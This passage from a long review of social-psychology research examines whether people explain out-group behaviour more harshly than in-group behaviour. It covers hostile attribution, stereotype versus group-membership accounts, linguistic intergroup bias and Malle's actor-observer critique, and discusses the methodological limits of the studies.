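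Textbooks have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from Hewstone's review than it supports. Lumen Learning's chapter cites him for the statement that competing groups come to see each other "extremely and unrealistically negatively". The review is a weak basis for that statement, because it found limited support for the ultimate attribution error and several groups that favoured the other side.

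### Groups that favour the other side

Pettigrew's claim fits least well where people explain the other group's behaviour more generously than their own group's. The Chinese in Malaysia did this, as did the Turkish adolescents in West Germany, who attributed their own group's examination successes to luck more than they did German successes. Women also did it in several studies from the early 1970s, in which both sexes tended to attribute a man's success to ability and a woman's to luck or effort. In Finchilescu's review, women account for most of the comparisons on success and failure that favoured the out-group.

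Most explanations of these cases rely on status. In Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory, people want to think well of their own groups and do so by comparing them with other groups. Members of a group at the bottom of a hierarchy may have trouble thinking well of it if they regard the hierarchy as fair and permanent. If they come to see the hierarchy as unfair, they may start to assert their own worth. Members of a group at the top can be generous toward others if they feel secure in their position.

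Some results fit this account well. Bond and colleagues (1985) asked men and women to rate explanations for behaviour that people associate with one sex. In Hong Kong, where women seemed not to contest their lower status, both sexes preferred the explanations that favoured men. In the United States, where the women's movement had made inequality a public issue, women preferred the explanations that favoured women. Finchilescu thought these findings had inadequate statistical support. Hunter and Stringer gave a similar explanation for the bias among Catholic boys. Catholics in Northern Ireland were more likely than Protestants to be unemployed and had lower incomes when they worked, and many saw this as neither fair nor permanent.

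Status is hard to separate from group size. Catholics were a minority in Northern Ireland, and minorities often discriminate more. Hunter and Stringer doubted that group size was the reason. Catholics are a large majority on the island as a whole, and earlier research had found that Catholics in the north thought of themselves as living in Ireland. Members of both communities could therefore believe they belonged to the majority.

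In Malaysia, it isn't obvious which group had the higher status, because the Malays were the majority and held political power but the Chinese were economically successful. Hewstone and Ward suggested that the Chinese there, who faced discrimination and had been through conflict with the Malays, were effacing themselves as a fearful minority. In Singapore, where the Malays were the minority, Hewstone and Ward suggested that the Malays favoured their own group because they were striving for recognition, while the Chinese already had recognition and did not need to assert themselves.

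This reasoning can explain both a minority that favours the majority and a minority that favours itself. Unless researchers say beforehand which minorities are fearful and which are striving, no result would count against it. Finchilescu made this criticism of the studies she reviewed. Researchers had usually brought in status after seeing their results, and had rarely asked participants how they saw the relations between the groups. She also pointed out that white Americans in Duncan's 1976 experiment with an ambiguous shove favoured their own group, although it had high status. This doesn't fit the idea that security might explain why Stephan's Anglo children showed no bias.

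Her own studies in Durban were a fairer test because she measured perceptions of the hierarchy directly. These perceptions mattered for explanations of inequality but generally not for explanations of one person's acts. There is therefore some evidence that status affects how people explain why one group is poorer than another. But Pettigrew's claim is about how people explain individual kindness and harm, and there status remains mostly a plausible after-the-fact explanation.

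Hewstone had also proposed that biased explanations help people gain or protect a positive view of their own group. Hunter and Stringer looked for evidence of this by measuring how strongly each boy identified with his community. The Catholic boys, who showed more bias, identified less strongly than the Protestants, with an average score of 33.2 against 38.2. Among the Catholics, bias and identification were almost uncorrelated (from −0.02 to 0.06). The biased explanations therefore do not seem to have made the Catholic boys feel better about being Catholic. However, boys who felt worse about their group may have been trying harder to defend it, and Hunter and Stringer can't rule this out because they measured bias and identification at the same time.

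### How much weight the studies can bear

Many of the samples are small. Hunter, Stringer and Watson studied only 21 Protestants, and with so few, a measured rate of 50% could easily correspond to a true rate of 30% or 70%. The finding that people were "two and a half to four times" more likely to give internal causes for the other side's violence is therefore a rough estimate, although its direction was clear in both communities. Khan and Liu had 293 participants but only 38 Hindus in Pakistan, so it is difficult to say much about that group.

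The effects can also be small. In Hunter and Stringer's study, the gap between how Catholic boys explained good acts by Catholics and by Protestants was about as large as if one boy in three had changed one of his four answers. The gap for bad acts was even smaller. Both narrowly passed the researchers' strict correction for running several tests, with test statistics of 2.64 and 2.60 against a threshold of 2.59.

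Stories let the researcher keep the act identical and change only the actor's group, so if participants explain the act differently, the difference can't come from the act. In films and news reports, the acts differ, and participants may know things about them that the researcher doesn't. But someone reading a story about a puddle has nothing at stake, may not think about groups at all, and may give whatever answer seems decent. The studies with the best control over the act are mostly about trivial behaviour, while studies of serious harm have weaker control and usually leave out kind acts.

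The choice of in-group can also affect the result. In two studies in China, Ma and Karasawa (2006) gave stories to 37 Hakka students and 53 Chaoshanese students, and found that the bias differed between an in-group of a suitable size and one that included too many people. The same people might therefore respond differently to the same stories if a researcher asks them to think of themselves as citizens of a country rather than as people from a region.

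Real groups also have unequal status and a shared history, so some researchers have used minimal groups instead. Finchilescu ran two such experiments, in which participants marked work by in-group and out-group members and explained its success or failure. As she expected, participants whose marks favoured one group tended to favour it in their explanations too, but the overall preference for the in-group was weaker and less consistent than she had predicted. She suspected that she had accidentally given the groups different status and that the procedure had other flaws, so the experiments are poor evidence either way on whether a group label alone biases explanations.

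Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers measured explanations differently. Taylor and Jaggi made participants choose a single cause, so any increase in internal explanations was also a decrease in external ones. Amarina and colleagues measured dispositional and situational explanations separately, which let them see that Muslims blamed the other side's disposition more but did not excuse their own side more by its situation. A single choice would have hidden this difference. Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as internal. Some mean a fixed trait, and others include any passing response to events, which is a poor guide to whether the perceiver thinks badly of the actor's character.

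Attributions to luck and effort are especially hard to score. Hewstone, Jaspars and Lalljee (1982) studied English boys at private, prestigious "public schools" and at state comprehensives. The public schoolboys attributed failures by comprehensive pupils to lack of ability and failures by their own group to lack of effort, which is clearly self-flattering. The comprehensive boys tended to say that public schoolboys succeeded through luck. They could have been belittling that success, or sensibly remarking on how lucky anyone is to attend such a school.

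The largest gap in the record is replication. Hewstone and Ward, Hunter and Stringer, and Khan and Liu all followed Taylor and Jaggi's general approach, but none repeated the experiment exactly. Since 2015, nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis pooling the existing tests, or a replication of Pettigrew's full four-cell claim that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. The 2022 survey about the Indonesian riots is consistent with the claim, but it is a new study and examines only harm.

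Research on self-serving bias in individuals is much more advanced. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of it, about fourteen times as many as Hewstone had for groups. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (2019) later pooled studies from competitive sport. It found some publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often, and average effects that differed by sex, level of performance and region of the world. Publication bias could easily affect research on intergroup explanations too, since that research consists largely of small studies with mixed results, but without a meta-analysis there is no estimate of how much.

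## Reading hostile intent into ambiguous out-group acts

Intergroup hostile attribution is the tendency to see more intent to harm in an ambiguous act when an out-group member performs it. When the flow in a canal drops overnight, or a boy bumps into another boy in a corridor, the intent is much less clear than in the newsreel films from Northern Ireland, where the attackers plainly meant to hurt someone. Researchers can measure the tendency by asking people how hostile an act was, then subtracting the average rating for in-group actors from the average for out-group actors.

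Even for harmful acts, results on this measure may not match Pettigrew's claim. As the example of the cruel landlord showed, someone can see hostile intent and still explain it by circumstance. A lower villager may also think that the gate fell shut by accident, but add that those people never mend anything. She then explains the harm by what the upper villagers are like, as Pettigrew predicted, without believing that anyone intended it.

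Group membership probably matters most when the act itself provides little information. Brown describes an experiment by Krueger and Rothbart in which participants read about a person's behaviour and judged how aggressive that person was. Their judgements depended mainly on the behaviour, but also on the person's gender, particularly when the behaviour only weakly suggested aggression.

### An ambiguous shove

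In *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (1976), Duncan showed white undergraduates a videotape that they believed was a live conversation in another room. Two men argued heatedly until one shoved the other. Duncan varied the race of both men, so some students saw a Black man shove a white man, others saw the reverse, and the rest saw two men of the same race. The students labelled the behaviour and explained why it had happened.

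According to Brown, over 90% of the students called the shove "violent" or "aggressive" when a Black man did it, and under 40% did so when a white man did it. The students also tended to attribute the Black man's shove to his character and the white man's to the situation. Unsigned study notes on Knowt, a weak source, give figures for the label "violent" alone of 75% for a Black man and 17% for a white man. These are compatible with Brown's figures, since other students could have chosen "aggressive". According to the notes, students used the label most often when a Black man shoved a white man, followed by Black on Black, white on Black, and white on white. If that order is right, the shover's race mattered more than the victim's.

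Duncan concluded that the idea of violence comes to mind more easily when white people watch a Black man, so they need less evidence before they call his behaviour violent. His experiment is an imperfect test of hostile attribution because calling a shove violent isn't quite the same as saying that the man meant to hurt someone, although most people would probably infer one from the other. Brown also describes the tapes as similar rather than identical, so one actor may have pushed a little harder than another, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

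A more serious problem is that all the students were white. Their answers could reflect a shared stereotype of Black people as aggressive rather than the actor's membership of an out-group. The answers of Taylor and Jaggi's Hindu clerks could also reflect a shared stereotype.

### Stereotype against group membership

Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, tested this with 40 Black and 40 white sixth-grade boys, typically aged 11 or 12. Correll, Park and colleagues, in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, describe the materials as line drawings with short spoken or written accounts of minor incidents, such as two boys bumping into each other in a hallway or a boy borrowing a classmate's pencil without asking. Sagar and Schofield changed the race of the boys by shading the drawings, while keeping the act the same.

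Both the Black boys and the white boys rated the behaviour as meaner and more threatening when the actor was Black. The white boys' ratings fit either explanation of Duncan's result, but the Black boys' ratings fit only one of them:

| Explanation | White perceivers should be | Black perceivers should be |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stereotype of Black people as aggressive | Harsher on Black actors | Harsher on Black actors |
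| Group membership | Harsher on Black actors | Harsher on white actors |

Both influences could operate at once, and some simple arithmetic helps to separate them. Call the effect of the stereotype *s* and the effect of group membership *g*. For each set of perceivers, take the average rating of Black actors' meanness minus the average rating of white actors' meanness. The stereotype pushes this gap upwards for everyone. Group membership pushes it upwards for white perceivers and downwards for Black perceivers:

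White perceivers' gap = *s* + *g*

Black perceivers' gap = *s* − *g*

So *s* is half the sum of the two gaps, and *g* is half the difference between them. Suppose white boys rate Black actors 1 point meaner than white actors. If Black boys do the same, *s* is 1 and *g* is 0, and the stereotype explains the whole gap. If Black boys instead rate white actors 1 point meaner, *s* is 0 and *g* is 1. If Black boys rate Black actors only 0.2 points meaner, *s* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.4.

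According to Correll and colleagues, the bias was similar among the Black and white boys in Sagar and Schofield's experiment, which suggests that group membership explains little of it. Sagar and Schofield concluded that the boys were applying a widely known stereotype rather than expressing hostility towards Black people. The inference about membership assumes that both groups knew the stereotype equally well and felt equally loyal to their own group. With only 40 boys in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of membership.

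The boys' other ratings show that people can read an act as hostile without having a low opinion of the actor. When Sagar and Schofield asked about the characters' personal qualities, the boys' answers generally depended on what each character had done rather than on his race, except that they rated Black characters as stronger, whether perpetrator or recipient. Duncan's students, by contrast, called the Black man's shove more violent and also attributed it more to his disposition.

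Sagar and Schofield also found that white boys were more likely than Black boys to see a threat in acts that involved no physical contact. This difference between perceivers could mislead a researcher who tested only white boys' views of Black actors and Black boys' views of white actors. If the acts involved no contact, the white boys would look more biased against the other group, even if they would have found the same acts just as threatening from a white boy.

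Later work on snap judgements of danger also favours the stereotype explanation. Correll and colleagues built a video game in which players had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. When players had very little time, they shot an average of 3.29 out of 20 unarmed Black men and 2.40 out of 20 unarmed white men. The size of the bias in reaction times varied with how players perceived the cultural stereotype of Black people, but not with their own prejudice. In a community sample, Black and white players were equally biased. The players judged what a man was holding rather than what he intended, so this is indirect evidence about hostile attribution. Similarly, Parenting Science's *Not actually angry* describes a study of how adults read children's faces, in which Black adults were as likely as white adults to wrongly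 think that a Black student was angry.

It is less clear whether people can be biased by a stereotype that they know but don't believe. Correll and colleagues describe two experiments that gave different answers. Devine (1989) showed participants words associated with Black Americans, too briefly for them to notice, and left out any words directly related to violence. The more of these words participants were shown, the more hostile they found the ambiguous behaviour of a person whose race Devine never mentioned. Lepore and Brown (1997) used words for the group itself rather than words from the stereotype, and only the more prejudiced participants then saw more hostility. This second result fits Pettigrew's view that prejudice magnifies biased explanations.

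A person who distrusts an out-group should be suspicious of anything its members do, whereas a stereotype should matter mainly for acts that fit it. Brown describes a study by Macrae and Shepherd in which people explained an assault or an embezzlement by either a labourer or an accountant. They gave more internal explanations when the criminal fitted the stereotype for the crime, as when the accountant embezzled. Similarly, lower villagers who think the people upstream are greedy may be quick to blame a dry canal on theft, but no quicker than anyone else to see malice when an upper villager jostles them at market.

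### Mixed results in children

Several studies have found results that the stereotype explanation alone doesn't predict. If it were sufficient, children of every background who knew the stereotype should judge Black actors more harshly. *Minority children's intergroup attitudes about peer relationships*, by Margie, Killen and colleagues, describes a 1991 study by Lawrence of children aged six to nine. White children judged Black characters' ambiguous acts more negatively than white characters' acts, but Black children showed no bias. In the arithmetic above, a gap of zero for Black perceivers means that *s* and *g* are equal and cancel out, so Black children may have felt both influences or neither. Lawrence showed only pairs of characters of the same race, so the study doesn't test how children interpret an incident between a Black child and a white child.

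In *European-American children's intergroup attitudes about peer relationships*, McGlothlin, Killen and Edmonds showed drawings of such incidents to 94 white children in the first and fourth grades of two racially mixed schools. In each of four scenes, one child might or might not be doing something wrong. In one scene, a child reaches for a dollar bill on the ground near another child whose pockets are hanging out, and could be stealing the money or picking it up to give it back. In another, a child stands behind a swing, and a second child is on the ground in front of it. Each participant saw every scene twice, once with a Black child as the possible wrongdoer and once with a white child. The possible wrongdoer always had a blank expression.

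The interviewer asked the children what was happening and how good or bad the character was for doing it, on a scale from −4 to 4 marked with frowning and smiling faces. McGlothlin and colleagues had predicted that the children would see bad intentions more often in the Black character, but found no racial bias in these judgements. But in some scenes, the children were less likely to think the two characters could be friends when the possible wrongdoer was Black. A child may therefore doubt that members of two groups can be friends without thinking that members of one group are more likely to steal.

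Margie and colleagues report that white children in schools where more than 85% of the pupils were white did show a bias in judging intentions on the same task. Everyday contact with Black classmates may explain the difference. However, the children were not randomly assigned to schools, and families who live near mixed schools may differ from others in many other ways.

Margie and colleagues then gave the task to 70 Black children and 80 children from other minorities, mostly Latin American and Asian American, at mixed schools. In certain situations, these children were more likely to see a character as the wrongdoer when the character was white than when the character was Black. A stereotype of Black people as aggressive can't explain this, because it would produce the opposite bias. Group membership could explain it for the Black children, but both characters were out-group members to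 the other 80. Margie and colleagues had expected those children to be biased against both. If they too were more suspicious of the white character, they must have distinguished between the two out-groups, perhaps because of how white children had treated them or what they had heard about white people.

Learning about stereotypes may make children suspicious of people who might hold them. *Stereotype Awareness* (Viadero, 2009) reports on a study of more than 150 children aged 5 to 11 in a suburban Chicago school district. As children learned of stereotypes about their own racial or ethnic group, they became more likely to see discriminatory intent in imagined interactions between Black and white children. Older children probably know more stereotypes and more about discrimination, so it's hard to tell which kind of knowledge mattered.

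Adults in some studies have also judged the out-group more harshly when a shared stereotype would predict otherwise. Sommers and Ellsworth, in *Race in the Courtroom*, asked students to act as jurors in interracial trials. In their first study, Black students favoured defendants of their own race, both in their ratings of guilt and in how they explained the defendant's behaviour. The defendant's race made no difference to white students' decisions. Applying the arithmetic to these results gives a negative *s*, as though everyone had a stereotype of white people as criminals. More likely, the white students' answers don't reflect everything they thought. Sommers and Ellsworth suggest that white people try to appear unprejudiced when a case makes racial issues obvious. If so, researchers can't use such answers to separate the effect of a stereotype from that of group membership.

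Recent studies haven't clearly reproduced Sagar and Schofield's finding. In Wefferling's *Children's Perceptions of Ambiguous Interracial Interactions* (2020), 41 children aged 9 to 13 watched cartoon clips of ambiguously aggressive incidents. She expected them to see Black characters as meaner and more threatening, partly because they would also see them as larger. The results didn't support most of her hypotheses, although the children did rate Black characters as stronger. Her sample was about half the size of Sagar and Schofield's, so she could easily have missed a moderate bias.

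Even the finding about strength may not hold for younger children. Wefferling and Muentener (2026) found that race affected adolescents' and adults' ratings of characters' strength, while children's ratings depended on what the characters did but not on their race. Judging strength is different from judging intention, but if children learn this part of the stereotype only as they grow up, the association with hostility might take time to learn too. That would help to explain McGlothlin and colleagues' null result with younger children, but not why white children of a similar age showed a bias in other schools.

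### Invented groups

Real groups come with stereotypes, so researchers create artificial groups to isolate the effect of group membership. Brown describes an early experiment by Howard and Rothbart (1980), who divided people into two such groups and gave them equal numbers of statements about good and bad things that members of each group had done. People later remembered which group was responsible for good behaviour equally well for both groups, but they remembered the out-group's bad behaviour much better than the in-group's. Membership in a newly created group can therefore affect which bad acts people remember, though the experiment didn't measure whether they thought those acts were intentional.

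Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*, did ask about hostility. They were studying displaced aggression, in which someone who can't retaliate against the person who angered them takes it out on another person who gives them a minor excuse. Their experiment on groups included 82 Chinese university students and had several steps:

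1. Students chose their favourite from each of 28 pairs of paintings by two painters, and the experimenter grouped them by the painter they preferred. To strengthen the groups, they also filled in a fake personality questionnaire and learned that people with similar answers would be together.
2. Every student tried to solve a difficult problem and received insulting feedback, with no opportunity to answer back.
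3. Another person, from either the student's own group or the other one, marked a second task. Some students received decent marks. The others received low marks and a remark that someone able to think independently should have done better.
4. Students rated how hostile this second person was on five items, each scored from 1 to 7, and decided how large a reward the person should get. Liu and colleagues treated a smaller reward as a sign of aggression.

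Adding up the five items gives a hostility score between 5 and 35. The averages were:

| Feedback on the second task | From an in-group member | From an out-group member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent marks | 9.05 | 9.29 | 0.24 |
| Low marks and a critical remark | 12.72 | 20.23 | 7.51 |

Students thus judged the groups almost identically when the feedback was decent, but saw much more hostility in low marks from an out-group member than in the same marks from an in-group member. A shared stereotype can't explain this difference, because the groups had only just been formed. Still, the out-group members' score was close to 20, the middle of the scale, so the average student wasn't convinced that they were hostile. Students were also harsher when rewarding out-group members who had given low marks, scoring 4.68 on a seven-point scale of aggression, compared with 2.61 towards in-group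 members who had given low marks.

The provocation in the second step was important because low marks seemed hostile mainly to people who were already angry. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, with 85 students and no groups, students who had just been insulted gave a hostility score of 21.10 to someone who marked them down, while unprovoked students gave 10.76. Everyone in the experiment on groups had been provoked, so it can't show whether calm students would also have been harsher on the out-group.

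Liu and colleagues tested whether angrier students distinguished more sharply between the groups. For judgements of hostility, they estimated the interaction between anger and group at 0.15, with a standard error of 0.11. They marked this estimate as statistically significant, but it is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about twice. It is therefore weak evidence that anger widens the gap. The evidence about aggression is stronger. Angrier students were more aggressive towards an out-group member who marked them down (slope 0.44, standard error 0.13), but not towards an in-group member (slope 0.01, standard error 0.16). The article's abstract and conclusion describe the direction of the group effect confusingly, but the averages are clear.

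The low marks were also less ambiguous than a bump in a hallway, because they came with a put-down. The experiment therefore shows that people take a mild insult more charitably from their own group. The groups weren't quite minimal either, because the fake questionnaire gave students a reason to believe they were more like their own group's members than the other group's, and they may have trusted people they thought were similar to them.

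Only 18 students received low marks from an in-group member and 22 from an out-group member. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7.51, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 3.6 to 11.4. The true effect could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the one Liu and colleagues measured. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance. A larger, preregistered version with a truly ambiguous act and some unprovoked students would be much more informative.

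Comparing the two experiments also gives a rough indication of whether the students favoured their own group or disparaged the other. Provoked students gave a score of 21.10 to someone with no group label who marked them down, close to the 20.23 for an out-group member and well above the 12.72 for an in-group member. The students may therefore have treated out-group members much as they would treat any stranger, and given the benefit of the doubt only to their own group. This would fit Khan and Liu's finding in India and Pakistan that people favoured their own group more than they derogated the other. However, the two experiments used different students, and no one in the second experiment judged a person without a group label.

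## What produces the pattern, and when it is a mistake

The insulted students in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have given the benefit of the doubt only to their own group. Psychologists have four main explanations for why people do this, or blame an out-group's character for harm they excuse in their own. People may be protecting the reputation of a group they value. They may expect bad behaviour from the out-group and attribute behaviour they expect to character. They may know less about the out-group's circumstances. Or they may have picked up a judgement of character from the wording of the account they heard.

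All four could be true of the same villager, but each leads to a different prediction, so researchers can try to separate them.

| Explanation | Why a lower villager blames the upper village's character | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a valued identity | It makes her own village look better | She becomes more biased when somebody threatens her village's good name |
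| Expectations from stereotypes | Taking water is what she thinks such people do | She explains any expected act by character, even a kind one |
| Less knowledge | She has never heard that their well failed | She becomes less biased when she learns about the well |
| Language | A neighbour told her that they "are greedy", rather than that they shut the gate | A stranger with no grudge comes to think badly of the upper village after hearing the same words |

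Several of the most direct tests measured how people worded their descriptions, so language is the best place to start.

### How wording conveys character

In 1988, the psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler sorted the words people use about one another into four levels, from concrete to abstract, and called this the linguistic category model. Harris (1993) explains the levels in *The Language of Bias*, and the next table applies them to a scuffle at the canal.

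| Level | A description of the scuffle | What the wording implies |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | He pushed my brother | One physical act at a particular time and place, with little judgement of it |
| Interpretive action verb | He harmed my brother | Still one event, but the speaker has interpreted it |
| State verb | He hates my brother | A feeling that outlasts the event but still has a particular object |
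| Adjective | He is aggressive | A lasting quality of the man, whoever he is dealing with |

A speaker could sincerely use any of these sentences, but more abstract wording makes the behaviour seem more lasting and revealing, and makes the claim harder to check. Bystanders can confirm that a man pushed someone more easily than they can confirm that he is aggressive.

In *Language use in intergroup contexts* (1989), Maass and her colleagues tested whether people describe different groups at different levels of abstraction. Harris describes their first experiment, which tested members of rival horse-racing teams from villages in northern Italy. Participants saw drawings of someone in their own team's colours or a rival's doing something good or bad. For each drawing, they chose one of four sentences, each from a different level of the model. They tended to describe a rival's bad behaviour and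 a teammate's good behaviour abstractly, and a rival's good behaviour and a teammate's bad behaviour concretely. Maass and her colleagues called this the linguistic intergroup bias. It parallels the pattern in Pettigrew's four cells, although nobody had asked the participants to explain the behaviour.

In a second experiment, participants described the drawings in their own words. Maass reports the same result as before, but Harris says the pattern appeared only for rivals, and that participants described their own team's behaviour abstractly whether it was good or bad. Harris also describes a study of how two Italian newspapers covered the national football team. The papers used more abstract language for unfavourable comments about the opponents than for favourable ones, but their comments about Italy were mostly concrete in both cases. The evidence from wording is therefore stronger for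 bias against the out-group than for flattery of the in-group. Studies of explanations outside violent conflict found the opposite, so bias in wording and bias in explanation may be different things.

Abstract wording also differs from an internal explanation in what it implies about cause. In the sentence "Jim hit John", most people see Jim as the cause, but in "Jim likes John" they tend to see the cause in John, presumably because he is likeable. Action verbs therefore make the subject responsible without implying anything lasting about him, while state verbs imply something lasting about the subject but place the cause in the other person. Arcuri and Maass (1993), in *Linguistic Intergroup Bias and Implicit Attributions*, used this difference to test which implication matters more to people. Their participants chose between an action verb and a state verb to explain successful and unsuccessful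 interactions. They preferred action verbs for their own group's bad behaviour, even though these verbs put more of the cause in the group member. They seem to have cared more about making the bad behaviour look temporary than about moving the blame elsewhere.

People may show this bias without noticing. People from two rival Italian towns showed it when they described particular acts, but not when they summed up what each town was like. In *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, Maass (1996) found that people could fairly easily avoid discriminating when they handed out rewards, but had much more trouble controlling how abstractly they wrote. Wording might therefore reveal bias in people who are trying to appear fair, as Sommers and Ellsworth suspected their white jurors were.

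Language can be a cause of the pattern, and not only a symptom, only if biased wording changes what an audience thinks. Maass and her colleagues concluded from a third experiment that abstract and concrete wording plays an important part in maintaining stereotypes. *Effects of Linguistic Abstractness in the Mass Media*, on newspaper articles about migrants, likewise reports that people who receive biased descriptions judge the individuals in line with the abstract descriptions. Nelson and Olson (2024), in *Origin and Maintenance of Stereotypes and Prejudice*, describe a simpler case with four-year-olds and an invented people called Zarpies. Some children heard a book that made general statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard that "this Zarpie" is scared of them. The general wording made children more likely to think that Zarpies share a deep, fixed nature.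 The children had no stereotype of Zarpies and no reason to dislike them, so the wording itself must have made the difference.

Abstract wording can also spread from one person to the next. In an experiment by Fiedler, Semin and Bolten, three people in a chain described social roles, such as a male finance manager, each working from the previous person's text. Abstract wording early in the chain led later writers to use fewer descriptive action verbs. After a few retellings, villagers might hear only that the people upstream are greedy, and not what happened at the gate.

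The effect on audiences isn't always easy to find. In *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions*, Collins and Clément tested wording about behaviour that contradicts what the audience already believes, and could not tell whether the wording mattered. For Pettigrew's prediction about kindness, this kind of wording would matter most, because a kind act by a disliked group contradicts what people believe about it.

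### Loyalty or expectation

The horse-racing result fits two explanations equally well. A team member may describe a rival's bad behaviour abstractly because it makes his own team look better, or because he expects rivals to behave badly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to study good acts that people expect of the out-group, or bad acts that they expect of their own group.

Maass, Giordana and Fontana studied men and women, who largely share the same ideas about what each sex is like. Harris reports that both sexes described typically masculine behaviour more abstractly when a man did it, and feminine behaviour more abstractly when a woman did it. In *Linguistic intergroup bias*, Maass (1995) found the same pattern among 151 northern and southern Italians, who described both good and bad behaviour more abstractly when it fitted the stereotype of the person's region. In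 another experiment, with 192 participants, Maass and her colleagues created the expectations themselves, and people again described expected acts more abstractly. A further experiment found equally biased language about individuals, so the bias can occur even when people have no group to protect.

Researchers now often distinguish the linguistic expectancy bias, which depends on whether an act was expected, from the linguistic intergroup bias, which depends on which group the actor belongs to. Schoel and Roessel (2014), in *Communication of stereotypes*, studied both among German and Turkish students at German high schools. To show how wording matters, they contrast saying that Cem doesn't know the answer to a maths question with saying that he isn't well educated. A teacher who expected little of Turkish pupils might say he isn't well educated without feeling any loyalty to German pupils.

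Expectation can't fully explain the bias, however, because threats to a group also make its members more biased. In 1996, Maass and her colleagues published a second paper titled *Linguistic intergroup bias*, this time on the motive to protect one's group. They threatened the group identity of some participants and then asked for descriptions of good and bad behaviour. One experiment involved 160 hunters and environmentalists, and the other involved 212 northern and southern Italians. In both, threatened participants used more biased language. Unless the threat also made them expect worse behaviour from the other group, it must have worked through their attachment to their own.

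The link with self-esteem is less certain. Among the hunters and environmentalists, those who showed more bias had higher self-esteem after the experiment but not before it. Maass suggests that biased language may have helped them keep a good opinion of themselves. Hunter and Stringer's Catholic schoolboys showed no comparable link between bias and identification with their community. In 1990, Hinkle and Brown reviewed research on in-group bias and strength of identity and found positive, negative and near-zero correlations.

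Harris used minimal groups to test whether loyalty alone is enough to produce linguistic bias. Participants rated their own group's traits more favourably, but their descriptions of good and bad behaviour showed no such bias. She concluded that stereotypes probably explain the bias better than loyalty does. Rubini (2007), in *Increasing group entitativity*, did find biased language in minimal groups, so the question remains open. Entitativity is how much a collection of people looks like a real unit, and Harris's arbitrary groups may have had too little of it to inspire loyalty.

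When Islam and Hewstone emphasised the categories "Hindu" and "Muslim" in an experiment with Hindus in Bangladesh, the participants' explanations became more biased. Either account of the bias could predict this, because thinking about the categories might remind a Hindu of her loyalties, of what she believes about Muslims, or both.

Andreychik and Gill (2009), in *Ingroup identity moderates the impact of social explanations on intergroup attitudes*, studied how people's explanations for a low-status group's disadvantage affect their attitudes toward that group. In four studies, blaming outside forces went with greater sympathy among members of dominant groups who identified weakly with their own group. Andreychik and Gill conclude that external explanations aren't inherently prosocial. Some other theories predict that such explanations make people defensive, which would make sense when the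 outside force is the perceiver's own group. For example, if an upper village is rich because it took the best land, one of its residents can attribute the lower village's poverty entirely to circumstances and still resent hearing about it.

### What people don't know about the other side

A villager hears about her own village's troubles every day but may never hear about those upstream. Nelson and Olson describe some ways people lose detail about out-groups. People tend to see out-group members as all alike and members of their own group as individuals. In research by Shelley Taylor and colleagues, people who had watched a discussion among Black and white speakers remembered the race of whoever made a comment better than they remembered which person it was.

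However, ignorance of circumstances can't produce Pettigrew's pattern by itself. A villager who doesn't know that the well failed should think the upper villagers greedy, but one who doesn't know about the district official's order should think them generous. For the pattern to reverse when the out-group is kind, a villager must also have some reason to look for circumstances behind its kindness but not behind its harm.

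Information also helps less than one would hope. Beal, Ruscher and Schnake (2001), in *No benefit of the doubt*, gave people two explanations for the same act, one favourable to the actor and one unfavourable. In ordinary conversation, people give more weight to what a speaker adds last, because they assume the speaker would add it only if it mattered. Beal and colleagues predicted that people would not do this when a favourable explanation of an out-group member's act came last, and the results supported them. The favourable explanation did not improve impressions of out-group members when it came second, whether it excused a bad act or gave them credit for a good one. The lower villager may therefore hear about the failed well and think as badly of the upper village as before.

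Ignorance does not easily explain this result, because the participants had the information. They may have trusted it less when it favoured the out-group, which either loyalty or expectation could explain.

Imagining the other person's situation may work better than hearing about it. In *The Effect of Perspective-Taking on Linguistic Intergroup Bias*, Scaffidi Abbate, Giammusso and Boca had participants write a short dialogue for a series of pictures featuring an Italian or a Maghrebi character. Participants asked to take the Maghrebi character's perspective described him less abstractly. The experiment measured only wording, so it doesn't show whether they thought of circumstances they would otherwise have missed.

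### Malle's objection to "person or situation"

The knowledge explanation resembles the actor-observer difference, the idea that people explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's actions by their character. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed it in 1972, and textbooks treated it as settled for decades. In 2006, Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of it from 113 articles. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect across those studies was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how it was calculated, and that it fell to zero after a correction for publication bias.

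Actors were more inclined than observers to attribute negative events to the situation, as Jones and Nisbett had predicted, but less inclined to attribute positive events to it. These opposite effects cancelled out in the average. Pettigrew predicted the same reversal between groups, with "us" and "them" in place of "me" and "you".

Two other results from the meta-analysis bear on research about groups. The asymmetry appeared when the event was hypothetical, which Malle and colleagues regard as a sign of an artefact. Most tests of Pettigrew's claim use hypothetical stories, so they may exaggerate how readily people explain other people's behaviour by character. Also, across 20 studies in which people explained behaviour in their own words, the average effect was 0.32, rising to 0.42 in the 10 that looked only at people who knew each other well. If ignorance of circumstances caused the asymmetry,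 it should have been weakest in those 10. Malle and colleagues then ran six studies using free explanations and varying how well people knew each other, and found no sign of the classic asymmetry.

Malle thinks these results are so weak because the division between person and situation is the wrong one. When people explain an intentional act, they usually give the actor's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the actor based the decision. Sometimes they instead give the background to those reasons, such as the actor's personality, upbringing or culture. A reason must be something the actor had in mind and must make the act look sensible from the actor's point of view, but background doesn't have to meet either condition. If someone says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, they don't mean that Kim thought about her laziness and decided to stay at home.

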